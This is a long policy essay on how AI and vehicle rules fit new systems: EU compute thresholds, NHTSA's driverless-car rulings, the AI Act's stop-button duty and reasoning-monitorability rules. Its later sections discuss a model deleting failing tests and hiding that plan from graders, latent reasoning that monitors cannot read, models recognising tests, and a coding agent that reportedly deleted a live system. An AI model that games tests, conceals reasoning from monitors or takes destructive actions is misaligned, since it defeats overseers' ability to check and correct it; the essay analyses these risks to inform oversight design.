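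Recital 111 describes training compute as one of several approximations of a model's capabilities, and provides for the threshold to change as training methods and hardware improve. On this account, training compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for the risk of large-scale harm.

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, used a threshold ten times as high. Companies had to tell the government if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to report how they protected the model from theft and how it performed in safety tests. The order was meant to cover models that could, for example, evade human control or help non-experts make biological weapons. The threshold was only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so the drafters apparently thought the same amount of compute was more dangerous in some fields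 than in others. They did not explain why the general number was 10^26. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. One of his reasons was that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the 10^26 threshold in its definition of a "frontier model" and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In the statute's findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

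Newsom's change of mind is less inconsistent than it looks, because a crude threshold is easier to defend when it has smaller consequences for developers. SB 53 mainly requires them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, whereas SB 1047 would have exposed them to lawsuits over how safely they built their models.

### Counting the operations

For most language models, a standard approximation gives the number of operations:

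training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The table applies the formula to two model sizes that Meta released in July 2024, each trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

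| Parameters | Calculation | Training compute | EU threshold (10^25) | US and California threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| 405 billion | 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 3.6 × 10^25 | Above | Below |

The smaller model would have needed about 24 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold, and the larger one about 41 trillion to reach 10^26.

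A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for any one token. The formula should count only those parameters, because the EU threshold is measured in operations and the unused parameters don't require any. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, well below the threshold, while counting all of them gives 6.0 × 10^25, well above it. A model's total size still affects what it can do, so two models with the same operation count may differ quite a lot in capability.

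### More than one purpose

The people who set these thresholds wanted to cover dangerous models, spare small companies, and give officials some warning before a model was finished. These aims can conflict. Suppose a start-up with twelve employees distils a small model from a large one, and the small model is unusually good at breaking into computers. Covering the model would address the danger but burden a small company. The aim of giving officials early warning hardly helps settle the matter, because distillation can take only days. None of the three laws ranks these aims, so an official who wants to cover the model and a start-up that wants it exempted can both cite the legislature's reasons.

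The same purpose can be stated at several levels of generality, as Scalia and Garner complained. The narrowest purpose of the 10^25 threshold would be to cover models at least as capable as GPT-4 was in 2023, which would include a small model released in 2026 that matches GPT-4. If the purpose is to single out the most advanced models at any given time, the small model falls outside it, and by now Meta's 405-billion-parameter model probably does too. If the purpose is to find models that could cause large-scale harm, whether the small model falls within it depends on what that model can do.

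The Act best supports the second version, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The European Commission adds that the class may change as the state of the art advances and society adapts to more capable models. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might therefore drop out of the class because its competitors had improved, even though it was no safer than before. Society's adaptation could justify that if, for example, vaccines and screening had improved in the meantime, but they may not improve as fast as the models do.

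An American case from 2026 raised the same problem. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets agencies exclude technology that poses a "supply chain risk", meaning a risk that "any person" may sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into, or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. The Department of War excluded Anthropic's model Claude after the company refused to relax contract terms against its use for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the exclusion, noting that restrictions trained into Claude had already stopped it from performing tasks for government users. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), they gave "manipulate" its plain meaning, which does not always imply a bad motive.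 Judge Henderson dissented, writing that she could not agree this was "the scenario the Congress had in mind" (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). She thought Congress was concerned with threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not with an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its product. The words "any person" favour the majority's reading, while "sabotage" and "maliciously" give the dissent some support. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that legislative history favours the narrower reading. That might not have persuaded the majority, because such history can show what prompted a law without showing that Congress meant to cover nothing else. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

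### Compromises and silence

Sometimes a rule has no single reason behind it, because legislators may support the same text for different reasons. Textualists stress this point, and the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle developed it in *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"* (1992).

The EU threshold is probably an example of a number chosen as a compromise. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models underlying AI products and proposed codes of conduct instead, while Parliament wanted binding rules. Under the deal reached in December, most providers of general-purpose models got light duties, providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations got heavier ones, and the Commission got the power to change the threshold. Someone who wanted strict rules could accept this because the Commission could add models later. Someone who wanted few rules could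 accept it because so few models were above the threshold. There may be no reason for choosing 10^25 over 3 × 10^25 except that enough people could accept it.

The negotiators also met in private. The EU's General Court ruled in *De Capitani v Parliament* (2018) that Parliament may not have a general rule of withholding the working documents from such talks. But those documents mostly set the institutions' drafts side by side, so readers can see what each side wanted, though not necessarily why.

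Biden's order gives even less evidence of its drafters' reasons. A common guess is that they chose 10^26 because no known model had reached it, so that the reporting duty would begin with the next generation. This fits with the number being provisional, since it applied only until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. But it is still a guess, so an official who relied on it to extend the order to a new kind of model would have been relying partly on their own reasoning.

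### How the number drifted from the danger

The reasons for the EU threshold are unusually well documented, but they depend on the factual claim that more training compute makes a model more capable and therefore riskier. Meyers and colleagues doubt that training compute is a sufficient or even necessary sign of risk, and recommend that the AI Office reconsider using it. The claim was reasonable in 2023, but developers have since found several ways to get more capability from the same number of operations.

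One way is to let a model reason for longer while it answers, which uses computation that a training threshold doesn't count. In *s1: Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues did this by adding the word "Wait" whenever their model was about to stop reasoning. Its score on a 30-question mathematics competition rose from 50 to 57 percent, a gain of only two questions, but without any change to the model's parameters. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, found a larger effect when it tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 in December 2024. The model solved about 76 percent of the puzzles at one setting and 88 percent when it used roughly 172 times as much computation.

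Developers also train models to reason well. The EU and California both count this training as training compute, but it can add a lot of capability for relatively few operations. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which it had released about six months earlier. Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI gained more from extra reasoning training on a smaller model than it would have from increasing model size again.

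GPT-5 was clearly better at mathematics and programming, so training compute ranks these two models in the wrong order. A compute threshold set between them would have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one. However, OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute again, so GPT-5 looks like an exception to the trend.

Distillation weakens the link further. For their 2025 paper on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba in two ways. The version that practised on problems and learned from its results scored 47 percent on the same mathematics competition, while the version that imitated answers from the much larger R1 scored 73 percent. There is little reason to think that distillation works only for harmless skills like competition mathematics.

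The researchers used about 800,000 examples for the imitation. Even if each ran to 10,000 tokens, one pass through them would take only about 1.5 × 10^21 operations:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (8 × 10^9) ≈ 1.5 × 10^21

That is about 0.015 percent of the EU threshold. Recital 111 also counts operations used to generate training data, but producing the examples would take fewer operations than training on them. Most of the compute went into the two original models, which anyone could download.

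New York's legislature tried to address this in its RAISE Act. As passed in June 2025, the Act also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. By the estimate above, the DeepSeek experiment would have cost a tiny fraction of that.

Each training operation also costs less than it used to, so more companies can afford to train models above the threshold. Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025, whereas the Commission could name only two in December 2023. The threshold was meant to single out the most advanced models, but it now covers many that are well behind them.

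Better training methods make it under-inclusive, because developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months (plausibly five to fourteen). At that rate, the compute needed falls to an eighth in two years. A developer who spent 6.3 × 10^24 operations in 2026, the amount in the first row of the table, could match a model that took about 5 × 10^25 in 2024, which is more than Meta used for its 405-billion-parameter model. The estimate is rough, and it measures how well models predict text, not how much harm they could help someone do.

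In December 2024 Meta released Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, and said that it performed about as well as the company's 405-billion-parameter model from July. Meta was promoting its product, but the two models' scores on several standard tests were close. The EU presumption covers only the larger model.

### The case for a cheap first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that regulators should use compute thresholds only to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then use other evidence to decide what precautions those models need. On this view, a threshold doesn't have to measure danger accurately, as long as it is easy to apply and catches most of the models worth examining.

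Compute works fairly well for this purpose. A company that trains a 7-billion-parameter customer service model on 2 trillion tokens can work out in a minute that it used about 8 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold. Testing that model for dangerous capabilities would take much longer, and the results would depend on which tools the testers gave it and how hard they tried.

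Officials can also apply a compute threshold before a model exists. Developers have to book computing capacity well in advance, so they usually know whether a model will exceed the threshold. The AI Act requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of exceeding it or learning that they will. Capability tests can't give that much warning because they need a model to test.

Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, replies in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is poorly understood and changing quickly. She thinks governments have not justified the numbers they chose, and that thresholds in their current form are likely to fail. This criticism is persuasive against a law that relies only on the number, but less so against one that uses it as a filter, because a filter can tolerate many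 errors if somebody corrects them afterwards. California's law has no quick way to add a dangerous model that falls below 10^26, although the state must review its definitions every year from 2027.

### Designating a model by what it can do

The EU can make corrections when the threshold covers a model it shouldn't or misses one it should. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue under Article 52 that, exceptionally, the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can change the threshold or add new ones through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that is quicker to pass than an amendment. Under Article 51(1)(b), it can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent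 experts.

Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider when it designates a model. The criteria include:

- the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- the results of benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- the number of users, with a presumption of high impact once the model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

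The criterion about tools matters most for agents. The European Commission explains in its questions and answers that a model below the threshold may pose systemic risk through its "scaffolding", the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. This is unusually direct evidence that the reasons behind the threshold can apply to a small model inside a capable agent. But the model's provider takes on the heavier duties only if the Commission designates the model.

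The questions and answers describe this power but don't name any model the Commission has designated. They date from March 2025, about five months before the duties on providers began to apply, so they can't show what the Commission has done since. The Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, so any designation should appear there.

Designation is also slower than a threshold. The Commission needs evidence about a particular model, and for a small model from a little-known developer, much of that evidence may appear only after release. If the developer has made the parameters public by then, the Commission can still impose duties on the developer, but it can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

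## When the purpose applies but the requirement does not fit

Even after officials decide that a rule covers a new system, the developer may be unable to comply because the requirement refers to a part or procedure the system doesn't have. In other cases, the developer can comply without changing anything, but this makes nobody safer. Both problems arose under American car safety standards when Google designed a car with no driver controls, and the regulator's lawyers went through the standards almost line by line.

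### A car with no pedals

In November 2015, Google asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, how the federal safety standards would apply to a car driven entirely by software, with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. NHTSA (2016) replied by letter on 4 February.

The standards define a driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system", and nobody in this car would fit that description. Google suggested that NHTSA could treat provisions that mention a driver as inapplicable, count the software as the driver, or count whoever sat in the left front seat. It wanted the solution to vary by provision. The software would be the driver who must be able to reach the controls, but a person in the left front seat would be the driver who must be able to see the warning lights.

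NHTSA decided that the software was the driver, reasoning that if no occupant can drive the vehicle, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". This was a generous reading, since software is not an occupant and does not sit behind a steering wheel. Anthony Foxx, then the Transportation Secretary, called the decision significant but said that manufacturers still had to prove their vehicles met the standards, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016).

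Treating the software as the driver did not settle whether Google's car met each standard. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA enforces the standards by testing cars itself, so it would not interpret a standard as allowing the car unless it had some way to check compliance. For each provision, the agency asked whether the car could do what the words required with software as the driver, and then whether anyone could verify that it had. The table gives some of its answers.

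| Standard | What it requires | NHTSA's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 110 (tyres) | An information placard on the driver's side of the car | Google can use the left side, as custom dictates |
| 135 (brakes) | Either a warning to the driver when brake linings wear out, or a way to check the wear by eye | Google can choose the second method, which involves no driver |
| 111 (rear visibility) | A view behind the car for the driver | The view can go to the software, but NHTSA has no test of what the software perceives |
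| 114 (rollaway) | The brake must be depressed before the car can leave "park" | No human foot is necessary, but NHTSA needs more information and a test |
| 126 (stability control) | Tests that measure the angle of the steering wheel | Google cannot certify the car, because it has no wheel |
| 108 (lights) | A headlamp switch that works by a movement of the driver's hand or foot | Google cannot meet this as written |
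| 135 (brakes) | A foot control for the service brakes | Google cannot meet this as written |

NHTSA treated the provisions on leaving "park" and on the foot control differently, though both concern pressing the brake. Standard 114 doesn't specify what has to press the brake, so software could do it. Under Standard 135, the brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control". NHTSA did not dispute that Google's software might pass every braking test, but it could not interpret the text to allow brakes without a foot control.

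For turn signals, NHTSA accepted Google's design under one part of the requirement but not the other. The standard requires a signal that cancels itself when the steering wheel turns back and that a person can also cancel with a "manually operated control". Google's car would cancel its signals according to the position of the steering rack, the part that a steering wheel normally moves. NHTSA agreed that this was what it would have intended if cars without steering wheels had existed when it wrote the standard. But the car had no manually operated control, so NHTSA could not find that it met that part of the standard. Like the judges in *Quintavalle*, the agency used the rule's purpose to choose among possible meanings of its words, but not to ignore any of them.

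The seat belt standard shows the opposite problem. It requires a belt warning system at the driver's seat. A software driver has no seat and wears no belt, so there is nothing for the requirement to apply to, but the people in the car can still die if they don't buckle up. Google wanted the left front seat to count as the driver's. NHTSA refused, but it pointed out that passengers could sit anywhere and recommended, without requiring, a warning for every occupied seat. That would be safer than what either reading of "driver" required.

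### Exemptions and new rules

NHTSA explained in its letter that it could not fix these provisions through an interpretation. An interpretation can clarify what a regulation means, but it can't make a substantive change to it or contradict its clear language, even if the change would be good policy. To change the regulation, the agency has to propose new text, take public comments and respond to them. NHTSA conceded that this process may be too slow for technology that changes quickly.

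In the meantime, NHTSA invited Google to apply for exemptions. An applicant has to show that its design is at least as safe as one that complies. In 2020, NHTSA exempted a small delivery robot made by Nuro from requirements for mirrors, a windscreen and some rear-camera features. The exemption lasted two years and covered at most 5,000 vehicles, and Nuro had to report on how they performed.

The foot control was clearly meant to let the driver stop the car, which Google's software could do without one. But a pedal may also let a human stop the car when the software fails. Google thought that passengers who could override the software would make the car more dangerous. NHTSA suggested in a footnote that Google might want to reconsider its view that nobody would ever need a pedal. If the pedal has this second purpose, NHTSA was not just being pedantic. Removing the pedal is then a decision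 about how far to trust the software, and it was reasonable for the agency to make that decision in public, with evidence, rather than in a letter to one company.

The drawback was that NHTSA took six years to rewrite the occupant protection standards and more than ten to propose a change to the pedal requirement.

### What the agency rewrote

NHTSA's *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2022), a rule issued in March 2022, changed the standards that protect people in a crash. It took effect that September (GAO, *Department of Transportation, National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*). In a car with no manual controls, the left front seat is now a passenger seat and has to protect a passenger. Jones Day's *The Regulatory Fast Lane* (2022) describes the rule as resolving ambiguities in how the standards applied to such cars. Steven Cliff, the agency's deputy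 head, put the principle well when he said that the driver changes from a person to a machine but "the need to keep the humans safe remains the same" (Roads & Bridges, *NHTSA finalizes occupant safety rule for automated vehicles*, 2022).

The agency did not try to foresee every design. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the agency wanted more research on unusual seating, such as seats that face backwards or are arranged in a circle. Cars with fold-away controls must meet the standards both when the controls are out and when they are stowed.

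NHTSA then turned to the standards that concern driving. In 2025, the Transportation Department announced three rulemakings, covering gear displays, windscreens and lights, according to Particle.news' *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Key Safety Standards to Accommodate Driverless Vehicles*. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Ditches Gear Shift Rules for Wheel-Free Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the agency proposed to drop the gear display requirement for cars without manual controls because, according to Truck Driver News, the display exists to help a human driver. Without a human driver, the requirement has no purpose, so the agency can delete it without replacing it.

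Brakes are different because a car without a driver still has to stop. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed to remove the requirement for a manual brake pedal in cars that only software can drive, while keeping the required stopping distances, such as about 70 metres from 100 kilometres an hour. According to the trade publication The Brake Report, the current test applies 65 to 500 newtons of force to the pedal, which presumably reflects what a human leg can manage. For cars without pedals, the manufacturer would specify the input instead. That would give manufacturers some influence over their own test, but an inspector could still measure the stopping distance.

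NHTSA extended the comment period by 30 days, to 26 August. Until a final rule takes effect, carmakers have to fit the pedal or get an exemption, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has largely avoided the problem by using cars with steering wheels and pedals. It now runs thousands of robotaxis in 11 American cities, according to Transport Topics.

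These changes do not test whether the software can drive competently. The old standards could concentrate on brakes, mirrors and lights because states tested drivers before licensing them. The new brake test would show that a car can stop within 70 metres once the software commands it to brake, but not that the software will detect a child in the road. Sidley observes that NHTSA has yet to propose performance standards for the automated driving systems themselves, so nothing yet replaces the human's driving test. When a requirement assumed a competent human, rewriting it for a machine may not be enough without a separate test of the machine's competence.

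### Stopping an agent that has already acted

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act rests on a similar assumption about people and machines. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Among other things, an overseer must be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button "or a similar procedure".

The safe state for an industrial robot is usually standing still, but the safe state for an agent is less obvious. Suppose a company uses a recruiting agent, which is high-risk under the Act, to sort 400 applications. Because of an error in its instructions, the agent rejects everyone without a university degree, sending one rejection every two seconds. A manager notices after five minutes and presses the stop button. The agent halts at once, as Article 14 requires, but 150 people have already received rejections.

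The manager can write to the candidates again, but some may have accepted another job or be annoyed. Stopping halfway can also make things worse. If the agent has cancelled ten interviews and the manager stops it before it sends the new times, ten good candidates will think they are no longer being considered. And if the agent has passed some of its work to other agents, stopping the first one may not stop the others.

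Gardhouse and Oueslati, two researchers at The Future Society, make this criticism in general terms in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (2026). They argue that Article 14 treats halting as straightforward, whereas agents place orders and complete transactions that nobody can undo, faster than people can follow. Their example is Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which they say deleted a live system in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour outage. (A coding agent would not normally be high-risk, so Article 14 would not have applied to it.) They also think that the Act relies too much on human attention, and that oversight of agents depends on technical infrastructure such as automatic logs and software that detects unusual behaviour.

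Both would help the recruiting company. With a log, the manager could see exactly which 150 people to contact. Software that detected the run of rejections after ten seconds and paused the agent would have limited the damage to five emails. But neither would recall an email already sent, so the company also needs a control that works before the agent acts. It could hold every rejection for an hour, or require a person to approve any action that the agent can't reverse. However, a manager who has to approve 400 actions will soon stop reading them, and Article 14 itself warns about people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

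This may not require a change in the law. "A similar procedure" is much looser than "a foot control". Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, with measures that suit the system's autonomy and context of use. A delay before irreversible actions arguably fits that wording already, so the Act may be more adaptable on this point than Gardhouse and Oueslati suggest. But a provider with only the text to go on could install a button, show that it works and claim to have complied.

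Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. European standards bodies are writing them at the Commission's request, and a company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. In May 2026, Gardhouse and Oueslati wrote that the standards for high-risk systems had slipped to late 2026. They want the drafters to explain how a provider can meet the oversight duties for an autonomous agent, preferably before those duties apply. The Digital Omnibus has delayed the duties to December 2027 at the earliest, so there is still time to do this. If a standard specified only a stop button, companies would build their products around the wrong requirement, which would then stay in place for years.

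### Why graders should not read the reasoning

A company's own rule can also stop fitting the systems it covers. In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for training its most advanced models in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI describes the guidelines as early and expects them to change. One guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

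The guideline concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, graders score the attempts, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The graders are often language models themselves. A separate monitor can read the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs of trouble.

Suppose a model has to repair a faulty program, and it writes in its reasoning that it will delete the failing test instead. A grader that reads this might give it a low score. The model could then score higher by repairing the program or by deleting the test without writing down the plan. Both earn the same score unless the grader also catches the deletion, so training may well produce the second behavior. The model would then still cheat, but monitoring its reasoning would no longer reveal it. Hiding the reasoning from graders removes this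 pressure, though graders can still score the model's answers and actions.

The rule can be hard to follow. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the outside safety group Redwood Research, discusses OpenAI's admission that graders had access to the reasoning in some of its training. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence, which was that the mistake had not made the reasoning less useful to monitors. That is reassuring about this accident, but the review was possible only because OpenAI found the mistake and published it.

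### Models that reason in numbers

The rule assumes that a model has written reasoning to protect. An ordinary language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers of computation to produce each word or part of a word. If a problem needs more steps in sequence than the layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The text is therefore part of the computation, which is partly why it is useful to a monitor.

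Researchers have found several ways to remove this need. Hao and colleagues, in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, fed a model's internal state, a long list of numbers, back into it as the next input without converting it into words. Geiping and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model that sends its numbers through the same group of layers many times before it writes anything. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a third approach, text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and refines it repeatedly. The paper treats these models as another family that can reason in ways readers cannot see.

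Such designs are attractive because converting a model's internal state into one word discards most of the information in it. A model that passes on the state itself might reason better or with less computation.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much room a design leaves for hidden reasoning. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computations that have to happen one after another. Opaque serial depth counts only chains that never pass through readable text. The paper gives an algorithm that calculates an upper limit for a given network. A simplified version, which counts layers instead of basic operations, is

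opaque depth ≈ layers × passes through the layers per step × steps between readable words

The table applies it to three invented models.

| Model | Calculation | Longest hidden chain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 layers, writes a word at every step | 100 × 1 × 1 | 100 layers |
| The same layers, used eight times at every step | 100 × 8 × 1 | 800 layers |
| The same layers, used once, with 500 steps between words | 100 × 1 × 500 | 50,000 layers |

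These figures are the most each design permits, and a model may use much less. But *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) argues that the limit is informative, because if a harmful task needs a longer chain of reasoning than the design allows to stay hidden, the model has to do some of it in words, where a monitor can find it. The paper recommends that companies track the measure.

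It isn't known how far companies have moved in this direction. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that no company has confirmed using a fully hidden form of reasoning in a leading model. However, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use its written reasoning, and that it can do far more without writing any. Press reports attributed this to a looped design like the second one in the table, which OpenAI has not clearly confirmed. Google DeepMind has described its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, as harder to monitor than earlier ones, although its reasoning is still legible.

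The grader rule applies differently to the three designs. With the first, hiding the reasoning from graders protects most of what a monitor needs. With the second, OpenAI could follow the rule fully, but it would protect less because more of the reasoning may go unwritten. With the third, the model writes no reasoning during those 500 steps, so the developer complies without doing anything. But the rule was meant to keep the reasoning honest enough for a monitor to use, and it can't do that when there is nothing for the monitor to read.

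### What could replace the requirement

A requirement that keeps a new system off the market tends to attract attention, because the company complains, petitions and lobbies until somebody deals with it. The company has no reason to complain about a requirement that its system meets trivially. NHTSA found the empty seat belt requirement because Google had sent it a list of provisions to interpret. Nobody has to send OpenAI such a list when it changes an architecture, so OpenAI would have to look for the rules that have stopped working.

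The smallest repair is to replace the old requirement with an equivalent one that serves the same purpose by different means. Examples include a seat belt warning for every occupied seat and a delay before an agent's irreversible actions. For hidden reasoning, an equivalent requirement might bar any tool the developer relies on to read the model's reasoning, whether in words or in numbers, from contributing to the training score. The reason for the old requirement still applies, since training against any such tool could teach the model to defeat it.

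This would preserve the principle, but the tools are not very good yet. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) surveys methods that translate internal numbers back into words or test them for particular signs. Some detect bad reasoning in models that researchers deliberately made to misbehave, and others recover part of a calculation. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* describes the study of models' internals as too immature to replace written reasoning soon. An equivalent requirement would therefore protect a weaker safeguard than the original, and a developer should not present the two as the same.

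Like the stopping distance, a performance test sets a result and lets the developer decide how to achieve it. The recruiting company could plant an error in a drill and count how many rejections go out before somebody stops the agent. For reasoning, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, and states that the company evaluates it during training and before deployment. This definition works for any architecture, because a developer can plant misbehaviour in a hundred tasks and count how many cases the monitor finds.

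OpenAI's leaders have since proposed industry-wide standards that cover different technical approaches. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, they want the criteria for passing a first capability threshold to focus on how well developers can monitor their models. They left open who would enforce the standards.

Performance tests are the best option where a good one exists, but monitorability is harder to measure than distance. Davies and Bearman audited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that developers mostly rely on their own private tests, which makes comparisons difficult. They recommend that companies report five indicators, including how much better a monitor performs when it can read the model's reasoning than when it sees only the model's actions. No developer reports all five, although each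 indicator has been reported by at least one. Davies and Bearman also want qualified outsiders to see the raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture, because otherwise nobody can check the numbers.

A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, as some Volkswagen diesel cars did. Their software detected emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines recommend that developers track whether their models recognise tests.

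If nobody has a good test yet, a time-limited exemption lets a company use the new design on a small scale while it gathers evidence. Nuro's exemption limited the number of vehicles, had an end date, required reporting and put the burden of proof on the company. These features make such an exemption safe enough to be useful. A developer could similarly let researchers train a hidden-reasoning model in isolation for six months, without internet access, and require a fresh decision before anyone uses it for real work. An exemption is less suitable when a system already satisfies the rule on paper, because the developer doesn't need one. The company would first have to change the rule so that hidden reasoning counts as a breach.

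The remaining option is to write a new rule, which is the only real option when the old requirement depended on something that no longer exists, such as a licensed human driver. For hidden reasoning, a company or a legislature could set a maximum opaque depth for powerful models. Officials could calculate a model's opaque depth from its design before training began, much as they calculate training compute. Like training compute, opaque depth would be an imperfect proxy. A developer could stay under the limit with a model whose written reasoning has little to do with its answers, and a strict limit might rule out a design that turned out to be easy to monitor another way.

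## How AI companies extend their own rules from chatbots to agents

An AI company that thinks its own policy has fallen behind can rewrite it in a week, while a regulator who thinks the same of a statute has to interpret it broadly or wait for the legislature to change it. Companies therefore seldom have to interpret their rules broadly, and arguments like the one over "serious incident" rarely come up. But if a company leaves a gap in a rule or weakens it, outsiders usually can't hold the company to the rule's purpose.

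The law has begun to limit this freedom slightly. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, and noted that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. Under SB 53, large developers must follow the safety framework they publish and give reasons when they materially change it. California can therefore enforce the framework, but developers still choose its wording.

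### Usage policies

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) set out what customers could do with the company's products. It applied to anyone who used them, whatever kind of system they were using, so it already covered customers who used Claude as an agent. Anthropic also promised to update the policy as the technology and its risks changed.

Customers might still not have known what the old prohibitions meant for an agent. Anthropic's help-centre page *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* confirms that the policy applies to agents and gives examples. The company plans to add more as agents become more capable. The table compares some of the examples with invented requests to a chatbot.

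| Harm | A request to a chatbot | A prohibited use of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Write an email that pretends to come from a bank | Create a website that mimics a legitimate one |
| Harassment | Write an abusive message to a former colleague | Coordinate a harassment campaign across several platforms or accounts |
| Surveillance | Guess someone's religion from a few pasted facts | Track someone's online activities without notice or consent |

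In each row the harm is the same, but the agent also does the work that used to limit how much harm one person could do. Someone who wanted to harass a colleague from fifty accounts once had to open and run them all. One false abuse report drafted by a chatbot is a nuisance, but an agent can file ten thousand, which can get someone removed from a platform. This probably explains why Anthropic's list includes manipulating online polls, sending abuse reports in bulk and spamming crisis helplines.

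Examples can also be broader than the harm they illustrate. One prohibits using agents to "use facial recognition or biometric identification software or websites", with no exception for consent. On its own, that would cover a photographer who asks an agent to sort wedding pictures by face. The heading refers to surveillance and unauthorised data collection, which supports a narrower reading. Anthropic could also reword the example if users objected.

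For hacking, Anthropic added a new section to the policy itself, not just examples. The section prohibits maliciously compromising computers, networks and infrastructure. Anthropic explained that more powerful capabilities had created risks such as malware and cyberattacks. It said customers could still look for security flaws with the system owner's consent.

OpenAI's usage policies similarly "apply universally" to its services, according to the company's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). The card describes the safety testing of ChatGPT agent, a product released in July 2025 that could browse websites, run code and read a user's files. OpenAI also wrote new restrictions for this agent, which should not gamble, buy regulated goods, search for personal data that people expect to stay private, or transfer money between accounts.

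OpenAI's restriction on transfers has no real counterpart in chat, because an agent making a transfer might send the wrong amount, while a chatbot explaining how to make one is harmless. The restriction applies even to customers moving their own money, so it seems to guard against accidents as well as misuse. Anthropic's guidance prohibits only unauthorised, illegal or fraudulent transactions. Neither approach is obviously better, since the stricter one may prevent accidents but denies honest customers a useful service.

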